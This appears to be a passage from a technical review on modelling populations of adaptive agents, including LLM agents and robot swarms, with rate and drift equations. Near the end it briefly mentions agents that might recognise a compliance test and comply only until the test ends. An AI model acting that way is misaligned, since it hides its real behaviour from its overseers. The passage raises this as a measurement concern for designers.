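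Dhayalkar then used the measured function in place of the language models to simulate populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. In each round, every agent heard one random neighbour. Varying the network, the average starting credence and the share of stubborn agents gave 1,620 runs per model. With four of the eight models, populations usually came to believe the false claims. These were the two smallest models, along with Qwen2.5 7B (83% of runs) and Gemma 3 4B (88%).

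A reader could not have predicted this from the table for the last two, whose average drift on false claims was slightly negative. Drift can have a negative average and still carry a group to high confidence if it is upward at most credences and strongly downward only near certainty. The table also averages over 15 false claims, while the groups discussed only two of them. A modeller therefore needs to know how drift varies with credence for the claim in question, rather than one average per model.

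Changing only the wording of messages could also shift a population's average credence. Qwen2.5 3B agents ended with an average credence of 30% when messages were assertive and 61% when they were hesitant.

The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in final average credence. Dhayalkar measured it with algebraic connectivity, which is zero for a network in separate pieces and rises as the network becomes harder to split. The classical theory would also predict this result, because in that theory connectivity determines how fast a group agrees, while the starting average determines what it agrees on. A bigger problem for the theory is that starting credences and stubborn agents together explained at most 23% of the variation. Connectivity may still affect the time to agreement, and network layout mattered a great deal for the simulated voters on rings and the learning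 programs described earlier.

The stubborn agents, which always stated 95%, moved the final average by at most 15 points. Raising their share to 10% cut the proportion of Llama runs that reached consensus from 100% to zero. Part of this drop may come from how Dhayalkar defined consensus, as a standard deviation below 12 points. If the standard deviation includes the stubborn agents, having 10% of agents at 95% pushes it above 12 points whenever everyone else agrees on a number below 55%.

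The study is a preprint, and its largest model has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. It replaces one fixed rule with another, because the simulated agents apply the same function in round 30 as in round 1. Each prompt contains only the agent's last answer and one message, so the agents have no history that could change the function. Modeling agents that read the whole discussion would require a grid with many more dimensions.

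### Fitting a drift and a noise term

If the modeller can't put agents in chosen situations, recordings of the group may be enough. The inputs are repeated measurements of a quantity such as the share x of agents at option A. The model for its change over a short time Δt is

x(t + Δt) − x(t) = F(x) Δt + √(G(x) Δt) ξ,

where ξ is a random number with mean zero and variance one. The drift F(x) is the average change per unit time when the share is x, and the noise term G(x) is the variance of that change per unit time. The modeller groups the measurements by x and calculates both in each group. Simulating the fitted equation then gives a forecast with its expected scatter.

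In the recruitment example, F(x) = (a − b)x(1 − x) and G(x) = (a + b)x(1 − x)/N. Because F depends on the difference between the recruitment rates and G on their sum, a recording can reveal both rates. With 100 agents, a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 per minute, A gains an average of 2.5 percentage points in one minute from an even split, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. About 200 one-minute changes observed near that split would give estimates of F and G with standard errors of roughly 10%.

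The fit says nothing about shares the group never visited. It also fails if x does not contain everything that affects the next change, and learning can hide this failure completely. In the earlier example where A's advantage declined as s(t) = 0.1e^(−t/20), a group that started with 10% at A stalled at 45%. A modeller who recorded only groups with that start would find that

F(x) = x(1 − x)[0.1 − 0.05 ln(9x/(1 − x))]

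fits the average perfectly. This equation has a stable mixture at 45%, so it predicts that a group starting at 70% will fall to 45%. In fact such a group would rise to about 95%, because A still has an advantage while the agents are learning to ignore its recruiters. The modeller could detect the error by recording groups with several starting points, or by comparing early and late changes at the same share.

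Researchers can also fit the opinions of individual agents in this way. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) models the shift in a language model's opinion after each round of discussion as drift plus noise. The drift includes the influence of the other agent, the model's own attitude to the topic, a tendency to agree with any statement, and a pull towards the first agent's initial opinion. The noise is larger when the model is less certain of its answer. With separate terms, researchers could tell whether an agent that moves away from its peer is reacting against the peer or returning to its own attitude.

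The fitted values do not carry over from one language model to another, so changing the language model behind the agents requires a new fit. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) fits classical opinion models to discussions among agents with assigned opinions, using six language models. How far the agents drift from their assigned opinions depends on the language model.

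### Debates that end in a biased consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, fitted an equation of this type to groups of language models that repeatedly choose between two options after seeing one another's choices. Let m be the share choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. In simplified notation, the equation is

m(t + 1) = tanh[(J m(t) + h)/T] + noise.

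Here J is the strength of conformity multiplied by the number of other agents each agent sees, h is the model's own bias, and T is its sampling temperature. The noise is smaller when agents see more of the others. De Marzo and colleagues used the same response curve without h.

The equation predicts that a small bias can produce a large majority once J/T exceeds 1. Suppose h/T = 0.1, so that agents uninfluenced by others choose the favoured option 55% of the time. The share of the group choosing that option settles at 60% if J/T is 0.5, but can reach 95% if J/T is 1.5.

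In experiments at low temperatures, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents that recommended investments agreed within a round or two on portfolios concentrated in the United States. Higher temperatures weakened the effect. A lower temperature also makes a single agent choose its most likely option more consistently, so conformity is not the only cause of the agreement.

Okawa estimated conformity and bias by fitting the equation to the observed changes between rounds. The best test used GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. Okawa fitted the parameters only to groups of copies of one model, then used them to predict the final votes of mixed groups. The predictions closely matched the experiments. As Okawa varied an artificial bias, final values of m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model groups but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones.

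The mixed groups were new data, although each result averaged only 20 runs and the task was the same one used for the fit. The theory also correctly predicted that mixing agents with different temperatures would reduce bias in investment advice and in judging chatbot answers. The agents in these last tests remembered only one step of the conversation. A group that kept records of its debates might become more or less conformist, and the fitted J would then no longer describe it.

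### A naming game with two acceptance rates

In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) reduced a language model's behaviour to two probabilities. Each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list, and the listener's language model answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents discard all their other words. After a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it isn't already there.

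The team measured the probability π of a yes when the word was already on the listener's list, and the probability φ when it was not. Suppose that only two words are left, that fractions x and y of the agents have only the first or only the second, and that a fraction z has both. The mean-field equations then give

d(x − y)/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)(x − y).

A small lead for one word grows if π is greater than (1 + 2φ)/3. If listeners never accept a new word outright (φ = 0), they must accept familiar ones more than a third of the time for the lead to grow. If φ is 0.5, they must accept familiar ones more than two thirds of the time.

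The team took both rates from the same runs the theory was meant to explain, much as Minegishi and colleagues did with their pull strengths, so the comparison is not a forecast. The theory worked well for two of the three models. Mistral 7B had π close to 1 and φ close to 0 at all temperatures, and temperature made no difference to how long its groups of 150 took to agree. For Llama 3.1 8B, higher temperatures lowered π and raised φ, and its groups took longer to agree.

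The results for Phi-3 14B were the opposite of those expected from the condition. At the lowest temperature, π was about 0.75, well above the threshold, but the groups were still using about seven words after 90,000 interactions. At the highest temperature, π was only 0.30, below the threshold, yet the groups agreed much sooner. De Nobili and colleagues attribute the delay to the length of the agents' word lists. At the low temperature, each agent accumulated more than 30 words, which the two-word equation cannot represent. They suggest that the groups could reach consensus below the threshold because they were finite and the rates changed over time.

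The rates changed even though the weights were fixed. In Llama groups at the highest temperature, φ started near 0.5 and fell as the group approached agreement. Constant values of π and φ therefore summarise a response that depends on what is on the list. The wording of the prompt may also affect the rates. The prompt showed the listener its own words and asked whether to add the new one, so a literal reader would say yes to unfamiliar words and no to familiar ones. The team acknowledges this possibility but did not test other wordings.

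De Nobili and colleagues propose measuring the two rates with a few test prompts before deploying a model. Predicting the time to consensus in new groups from those measurements would be a real test of the theory.

### Correct, uncertain and wrong answers

Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, model a network of language models that answer the same question, each with its own private evidence. An agent's answer is correct (T), uncertain (D) or hallucinated (H), which here means wrong. If κ_DH is the probability that an agent goes from uncertain to wrong when it next answers, and the other symbols follow the same pattern, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

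dρ_H/dt = ρ_D κ_DH + ρ_T κ_TH − ρ_H(κ_HD + κ_HT).

The probabilities of changing answers depend on the current share of each of the three answers. Modellers estimate these probabilities by fitting a logistic formula to observed changes of answer, then use the equation to calculate the long-run share of correct answers.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the fitted model reaches the same equilibrium from any start if agents do not respond too strongly to the group. If every transition has a probability of at least ε, the sensitivity of these probabilities to the group's composition must be below 3ε. For ε = 5%, moving a tenth of the agents from one answer to another must change the probability of any transition by less than 1.5 percentage points. Strongly conformist groups, including those that can settle on either of two answers, would not meet this condition.

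The team supports the equation with a derivation and this proof, but not with a forecast for unseen groups. They note that the equation's accuracy for real networks depends on the approximations. The agents' private evidence may cause errors. In the team's example, one agent knows that Alice put her book in the drawer, while another knows only that she left the room. If both answer "don't know", the model treats them alike, but the first is more likely to find the correct answer next time. The fitted probabilities would then be averages over both kinds of agent, and would change as the better-informed agents leave the uncertain state.

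### Short bursts instead of an equation

In the early 2000s, the chemical engineer Ioannis Kevrekidis and his colleagues developed a method they called equation-free, for systems that people can simulate in detail but cannot describe as a whole with an equation. It needs a simulator and a small set of quantities, such as the share x, that should determine how the group changes.

The modeller first creates many detailed groups that all have the same x, a step called lifting. Each group runs for a short time, and the modeller discards the beginning of the run, when the other details are still settling. The modeller then averages x over the groups at two later moments and calculates its rate of change from the difference. Assuming that this rate will hold for a while, the modeller projects x forward and creates new groups with the projected value. The same short runs can also locate a settled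 state, a value of x that they leave unchanged on average, even if the state is unstable and no long simulation would stay there.

In the recruitment example, a one-minute burst starting at 10% raises A's average share to 10.9%. Extending the slope for another four minutes gives 14.7%, while the exact answer is 15.5%. The modeller simulates only one minute in five, but averaging out random variation may take so many simulations that this saves no computation. With 100 agents, a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the change in one minute has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Estimating the slope to within 0.1 points per minute requires simulating about 450 groups, and extending the slope multiplies any remaining error.

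Lifting is difficult with adaptive agents because the modeller has to give each new agent a memory. If memories adjust within the burst, a poor choice does little harm. If they change slowly, the new groups keep their artificial memories and x changes at the wrong speed, so the modeller also has to track the distribution of memories or policies. The modeller can test for this by creating groups with the same x but different histories. If the slope of x differs between their bursts, the group's equations need more variables than x.

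This method could suit agents with written notes because it doesn't need a table of their possible states. But no burst shows what agents will do after retraining.

### Models learned from robot swarms

Rates that can be derived from geometry do not need to be fitted. In *Characterizing the Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors*, Harwell, Sylvester and Gini (2021) revised Lerman and colleagues' foraging equations and cut the number of free parameters from five to one by deriving most rates from the arena and the robots. The derivation assumes that the robots have no memory and are sparse enough to rarely interfere with one another.

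In *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors*, Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2021) instead learned two models from 500 simulations of up to 30 robots. In each simulation, the robots followed a different random policy. One model is a neural network that estimates the swarm's performance from the share of robots in each local state, such as having three neighbours within range. The team tested it on new random policies, in a smaller arena and in arenas with rooms and corridors. Its estimates tracked performance almost perfectly in three tasks where robots had to gather. They were less accurate in foraging, because the amount of food at the nest depends on earlier events and the network's input describes only the present moment.

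The network also worked for robots that moved differently from those it was trained on, provided they had the same sensors and task. A change of policy does little harm here because the network only links present states to present performance and does not predict which states will come next.

Coppola and colleagues' other model does that, and it separates a robot's choice of action from the results of that action. For each action, it records the probability of changing from one local state to another. Suppose an isolated robot finds a neighbour 30% of the time when it moves and 10% of the time when it stays still. If it moves half the time, its overall chance of finding one is 20%. If it learns to move 90% of the time, the modeller can calculate the new chance, 28%, without another measurement.

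This calculation is reliable when one robot changes its policy. When all of them do, the measured probabilities can change too, because a robot that stays still finds a neighbour only if another robot comes to it. So although the team's model accounts for changes in a robot's own choices, it needs new data after a large change in the swarm's behaviour.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, keep the form of the equation fixed but let its parameters vary. Their equation describes the density of robots in each phase of a task, with terms for directed movement, spreading out and switching phase. A neural network in each robot sets the strengths of these terms, within fixed limits, from the robot's observations and memory. Training rewards success at the task and penalises departures from the density equation. To forecast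 such a swarm, a modeller would still have to predict the parameter values the networks will set.

### Testing whether a measured rule lasts

The experiments by Dhayalkar, Okawa, and De Nobili and colleagues used models with fixed weights and short prompts, which gave the agents little opportunity to change their rules. To test whether experience changes a rule, an experimenter could probe agents before and after a long interaction, without clearing their memories. If the answers to the same situations differ, the experimenter can repeat the probe at several points and check whether the change follows a rule of its own. If it does not, the original measurements are valid only for about as long as the answers stay the same.

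None of the three studies tested its fitted rule on a population already in use, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Owners there can change an agent's instructions or replace its language model, and agents can choose whom to answer. A modeller could fit a drift and a noise term to one month of activity and predict the next month before looking at it. The forecast should at least beat the assumption that nothing will change. If it failed, the modeller would need records of model and prompt changes to tell whether the agents had learned or their owners had changed them.

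## Limiting adaptation so that the models keep working

Someone who builds agents can choose rules that a population model describes well, rather than having to measure the rules of agents that other people built and hope that they last. Lerman and colleagues propose designing agents to match the approximations behind the equations, so that the group will behave as the equations predict. Their example is a computerised market, which is easy to analyse if its agents satisfy the assumptions of perfect competition. They admit that such restrictions may limit the system's performance, but think a system that is easier to understand may be worth the loss.

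### From the group's behaviour to the agents' rates

With fixed-rule agents, a designer can run the derivation backwards, starting with the desired head counts and ending with each agent's rates. Berman, Halasz and colleagues (2009), in *Optimized Stochastic Policies for Task Allocation in Swarms of Robots*, did this for robots that divide themselves among several tasks without communicating. A robot at task i switches to task j at a constant rate k_ij, so the fraction x_i at task i follows

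dx_i/dt = Σ_j k_ji x_j − Σ_j k_ij x_i.

If robots can move from any task to any other, directly or through other tasks, this equation has one settled state, which the swarm approaches from any start. The designer looks for rates that make this state match the target. The robots don't influence each other, so the mean-field approximation introduces no error.

Many sets of switching rates lead to the same target. To keep 20% of robots at task 1 and 80% at task 2, the rate from task 1 to task 2 must be four times the reverse rate. With rates of 0.04 and 0.01 per minute, the swarm settles in about 1/(0.04 + 0.01) = 20 minutes. Robots keep switching after that. In a swarm of 250, about four change task each minute without changing the totals. Doubling both rates halves the settling time but doubles this continued switching. Berman and colleagues' method searches for rates that settle the swarm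 quickly while keeping the continued switching within a given limit.

They tested it on 250 simulated robots guarding four campus buildings. The robots started at two of the buildings and had to spread across all four in the proportions 10%, 40%, 20% and 30%. Their average distribution over 40 runs stayed close to the prediction of an equation that included travel times, which the team had measured in the simulation.

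Designing a group is harder when its members influence each other. Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, started from the honeybee equations and set the abandonment rate to zero, so that complete consensus was possible. If an option of quality v has discovery rate kv and recruitment rate hv, consensus on the worse option B is unstable when

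k v_A > (k + h) v_B.

The team wanted a reliable choice whenever B was at least 15% worse than A. Substituting v_B = 0.85 v_A into the condition gives k > 5.7h, so they chose h = 0.1 and k = 0.6 per second. With these values, an agent that updates every 0.2 seconds discovers an option of quality 0.9 with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 11% per update. When the difference exceeded 15%, at least 90% of the simulated groups that decided in time chose correctly, except among groups of ten agents.

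The agents could differ from one another. In another version, each agent had its own quality threshold and was more likely to respond to options above it. The designers chose the distribution of thresholds so that the average response matched the equations. The match is exact only if agents draw a new threshold for every decision, but fixed thresholds also worked well for recruitment, because agents kept meeting partners with different thresholds.

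Reina and colleagues also designed the agents' behaviour to keep them well mixed. In a simulation, 500 agents searched an open plane for the better of two sites. They could interact only in a home area, to which they regularly returned, and about 10% were there at any time. The simulated groups ended up close to the predicted mixture, but the agents had no physical size, so they could not get in each other's way. This kind of mixing slows recruitment. Because an agent can interact only a tenth of the time and updates once per second, its average recruitment rate cannot exceed 0.1 per second.

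### Restricting when and what agents learn

Agents that learn need further constraints, each of which keeps a different assumption of the model valid. If they may learn only at scheduled times, their rules stay fixed between updates, and an ordinary rate equation applies until the next one. When the interval between updates is five times the group's settling time, less than 1% of a disturbance remains when the rules next change. This spacing enforces the separation between learning and settling that the two-timescale theorem assumes. Collecting a large batch of experience before each update also makes the update less noisy, but it can keep a group in a poor equilibrium for longer.

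Updating every agent at once can cause swings, however. In the version of Arthur's bar where people tolerate different crowds, errors change sign and grow 2.5-fold each week if everyone expects last week's attendance. If only a random fraction f reconsiders and everyone else repeats last week's choice, the error is multiplied by

1 − 3.5f.

With f = 1/5, it shrinks by 70% each week. A designer may therefore do better to stagger the updates, although some learning would then be under way all the time. The simulations by Jung and colleagues support slow updating but do not test a schedule, because the agents copied each other at random moments.

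Capping memory restores the Markov property with a manageable number of states, as it did for the language models that remembered five encounters. The cap has to cover every place an agent can store information. A language model that forgets each conversation but can write to a shared file has no effective cap. The modeller can treat the file as part of the surroundings, but this helps only if a few numbers describe everything in it that affects behaviour.

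Restricting agents to a small, fixed set of policies keeps the list of states complete. Agents can still learn which policy works best, and the model needs one equation for the share of agents using each policy. Jung and colleagues' theory lets agents jump between policies in such a set at specified rates, though the examples they tested used policies that vary continuously. Limiting only an agent's actions does not keep the set small, because an agent with two actions and ten yes-or-no observations still has 2^1,024 ways to match actions to observations. A small set therefore severely restricts agents, who cannot discover a good policy that the designer left out.

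Hiding partners' identities restores anonymity and can even help, as removing labels did in Del Giudice and colleagues' mixed groups of language models. But an agent that can't recognise its partner can't return a favour, so the group loses the repeated play that sustained cooperation in *CoopEval*. Agents may still recognise each other by writing style or location. Assigning partners at random for every encounter makes these clues less useful in a large group, because the same two agents rarely meet again.

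### Enough exploration for a single settled state

A group can meet all these constraints and still have several settled states, or cycle between policies forever. Random exploration can prevent both. In the learning equations of Sato and colleagues, the exploration rate is T = α/β, the rate of forgetting divided by the agent's sensitivity to its scores. If one action earns ΔR more than another, the odds of choosing it over the other level off at e^(ΔR/T), so raising T brings the agent closer to using all actions equally.

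Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that N learners following these equations reach the same settled state from any start, in any game with finitely many actions, if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > δ(N − 1).

Here δ is the most that one other agent can change an agent's reward for any action by changing what it does. All the others together can therefore change that reward by at most δ(N − 1). Above the bound, each agent responds so weakly to the others that changes in their policies die out instead of reinforcing each other.

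Consider a matching game in which each agent chooses A or B and earns one point for every other agent that chooses the same. One agent can change another's reward by one point, so δ = 1. Five agents need an exploration rate above 4, and 200 agents need one above 199. At the bound, an agent whose companions all choose A chooses A itself with probability

1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 73%,

whatever the size of the group. The group's only settled state is an even split, in which agents earn half as many points as they would if everyone agreed. The guarantee holds because exploration has made agreement impossible.

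The bound is also stricter than the matching game requires. Solving the game's equations shows that T > (N − 1)/2 is enough for a single settled state, but the theorem has to cover every game with the same δ and N. Whether the bound grows with N depends on how the agents are rewarded. If the reward is the fraction, rather than the number, of others that match them, δ is 1/(N − 1), and the bound is T > 1 for a group of any size. This version of the reward suits population models, in which agents usually respond to fractions.

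When agents interact only with neighbours, the number of neighbours can matter more than the size of the group. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, looked for conditions that take the network into account, and Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the analysis to random networks. If every pair of neighbours plays the same game, the condition is

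T > δ_I ρ(G).

The factor δ_I measures how far neighbours' interests coincide. It is zero if one neighbour's gain is always the other's loss, in which case any positive exploration is enough, and 2 in the matching game. The factor ρ(G) is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who is linked to whom. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, it equals that number. The matching game then gives these bounds:

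| Agents | Bound from group size | Bound from the network, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 20 | 19 | 8 |
| 200 | 199 | 8 |

With five agents, everyone is linked to everyone, so both bounds describe the same group and the network bound is just less exact. With 200 agents, the network makes a large difference, but part of the difference is due to scale, because an agent with four neighbours also has fewer points to gain from matching them. The advantage is clearer if one option has a value of its own. Suppose A always earns five extra points. An agent whose neighbours are evenly split then chooses A 65% of the time at T = 8, but only 50.6% of the time at T = 199.

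Leonte and colleagues report that learning settled in simulated groups of 200 agents on sparse networks, even with low exploration rates. They contrast this with earlier work in which every agent affected every other and learning failed to settle with as few as five agents. A designer can often influence the number of links, for example by changing robots' communication range. But the average number of neighbours can be misleading if the network has hubs. If one agent is linked to 100 others that have no other links, the average is about two neighbours, but ρ(G) is 10.

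Agents can explore heavily for a while and then stop, to try to avoid the loss of performance. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) analyses this for two agents with two actions each. In some games, the agents reach the same equilibrium wherever they started. In others, the equilibrium depends on how well the two agents synchronise their changes, and nobody can predict it in advance.

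### Robots that copy better-scoring neighbours

*Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (Ben Zion, Fersula and colleagues, 2021) describes a swarm that meets several of these constraints. Its 64 Kilobots moved in a round arena 150 cm across and had to gather in a lit spot covering 6% of the floor. A robot ends up there if it wanders in the dark and stops when its light sensor reads above a suitable threshold, but the robots started with random thresholds, many of them useless.

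Each robot scored itself by averaging its last 250 light readings, and continually broadcast its score and policy to robots within 7 cm. A robot that received a higher score than its own copied the sender's policy. Robots had no update schedule and could copy at any encounter. They did not use the messages to recognise individuals, so interaction was anonymous. The 64 robots started with at most 64 policies, and because the team used no mutations, copying could only reduce that number.

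To describe how a correct policy spreads, let x be the fraction of robots that have one, c the number of robots per unit area and k a constant for how readily robots meet. When a robot with a correct policy meets one with a wrong policy, the correct one spreads with probability f₊ and the wrong one with probability f₋. Then

dx/dt = k c (f₊ − f₋) x (1 − x).

This is the recruitment equation again, with s = kc(f₊ − f₋). The correct policy spreads if robots that have it usually score higher. But a robot with a useless policy sometimes scores higher because it happened to spend time in the light, and its neighbours then copy it.

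The experiment supports the direction of this prediction. Over four runs, the share of robots in the light rose to about 40%, compared with 6% for robots placed at random. But the team did not fit the equation to the learning curve, and there are reasons to doubt that s stays constant. Scores are a poor guide to which policies are better until some robots have found the light. A robot also keeps its old light readings when it copies a policy, so for the next 250 readings its score partly reflects the policy it has given up.

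A stricter comparison used robots with policies programmed in advance. If robots move at speed V₁ in the light and V₀ in the dark, and the light covers a fraction σ of the floor, the predicted share in the light is

1/[1 + (V₁/V₀)(1/σ − 1)].

With a quarter of the floor lit, the formula gives shares of 25% for robots that ignore the light, 40% for robots that halve their speed in it and 83% for robots that slow to a fifteenth. The measured shares matched these without any fitted constants. This confirms the link between a policy and its result that the learning equation relies on, at least in a well-mixed swarm, but it does not test how fast policies spread.

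The robots in the swarm were on average more than 16 cm apart, well beyond the range of their messages, and most could not communicate at any given moment. The team let the robots collide instead of programming them to avoid each other, which kept them moving and changing neighbours and so spread policies through the whole swarm.

Contact also kept robots out of the light. In swarms programmed with the correct policy, a simple equation for randomly wandering robots predicted arrivals well for about ten minutes. By then, robots that had stopped at the edge of the lit spot were blocking the way. How full the spot became depended on the shape of a plastic shell around each robot. One design turned a robot towards whatever it hit, so newcomers pushed the others further in and filled the spot. The other design turned it away, so newcomers slid off and the centre stayed partly empty.

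Both designs did about equally well while learning in the laboratory. In longer simulations, the share of robots in the light reached about 55% with the pushing design and stayed near 40% with the sliding one. The equation for x is the same for both designs because it counts the robots that have a correct policy, whether or not they can use it. Crowding could also slow the learning itself, since a robot with a correct policy that can't get into the light earns a low score. Ben Zion and colleagues conclude that future models need to include differences in density across the arena.

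### What the constraints cost and who keeps to them

Constrained agents may do worse than free ones, as they do in the matching game. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras also simulated games in which total payoffs fell as higher exploration pushed the agents towards equilibrium. They proved that, under some conditions, learners that never settle earn more on average than they would at the equilibrium. A designer who needs only a good long-run average might therefore leave such learners free and predict the average. If the group must behave the same way every time, the loss may be acceptable, but the designer should measure it. Rerunning the same task with one constraint removed at a time would show how much each constraint lowers performance and how much it improves the forecasts.

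An agent can also gain by breaking a constraint that the others follow. In the example where A earns five extra points, an agent that explores at T = 8 among evenly split neighbours collects an average of 3.3 of those points per round. If it stopped exploring, it would collect all five. A robot has no motive to break the constraint unless somebody programs it to have one, but agents with different owners may have one.

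Even a few violations can matter. Suppose that some of the light-seeking robots have a wrong policy, never change it and always broadcast the highest possible score. Every robot that meets one copies its policy. If they make up a fraction ℓ of the swarm, the equation for x settles at

1 − ℓ[1 + 1/(f₊ − f₋)].

When f₊ − f₋ = 0.2, one such robot among 64 reduces the share with a correct policy from 100% to 91%, and eleven reduce it to zero. These figures are illustrative, because the team did not measure f₊ or f₋.

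Some constraints are easier to enforce outside the agent. A messaging system can remove names and pair agents at random, and whoever runs the agents can clear their memories or reject updates between scheduled dates. Exploration is harder to impose in this way. Suppose the system replaces 20% of all choices in the matching game with coin tosses, while the agents always follow the majority. If everyone intends to choose A, 90% of the choices are still A, so A remains the best reply. The same is true of B, so the group keeps both settled states. The theorem requires agents that respond gradually to differences in reward, and adding random errors after they choose doesn't make them do so.

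A designer who controls only some of the agents can't rely on the theorem. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) describes 100 runs of a competitive game with seven agents, of which only agents 1, 2 and 3 explored. Those three settled on the same policies every time, but agents 4 and 6 ended up with different policies in different runs. When all seven explored, they reached a unique outcome. A designer who controlled only the three exploring agents could still predict their policies in this game, but not those of the whole group. In other groups, designers could treat the agents they don't control as a separate type, if those agents' rules are stable enough to measure.

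Designers also have to check whether agents comply. To test a memory cap, they can give agents different histories that end with the same permitted records and compare the agents' next choices. Checking exploration takes more data. At T = 8, an agent should choose the worse of two options 35% of the time if their rewards differ by five points. Detecting a drop to 30% with reasonable confidence takes about 800 choices, all made while the rewards stay the same. Ordinary activity is a better source of these choices than a special test, because an agent that recognises the test might comply only until the test ends.
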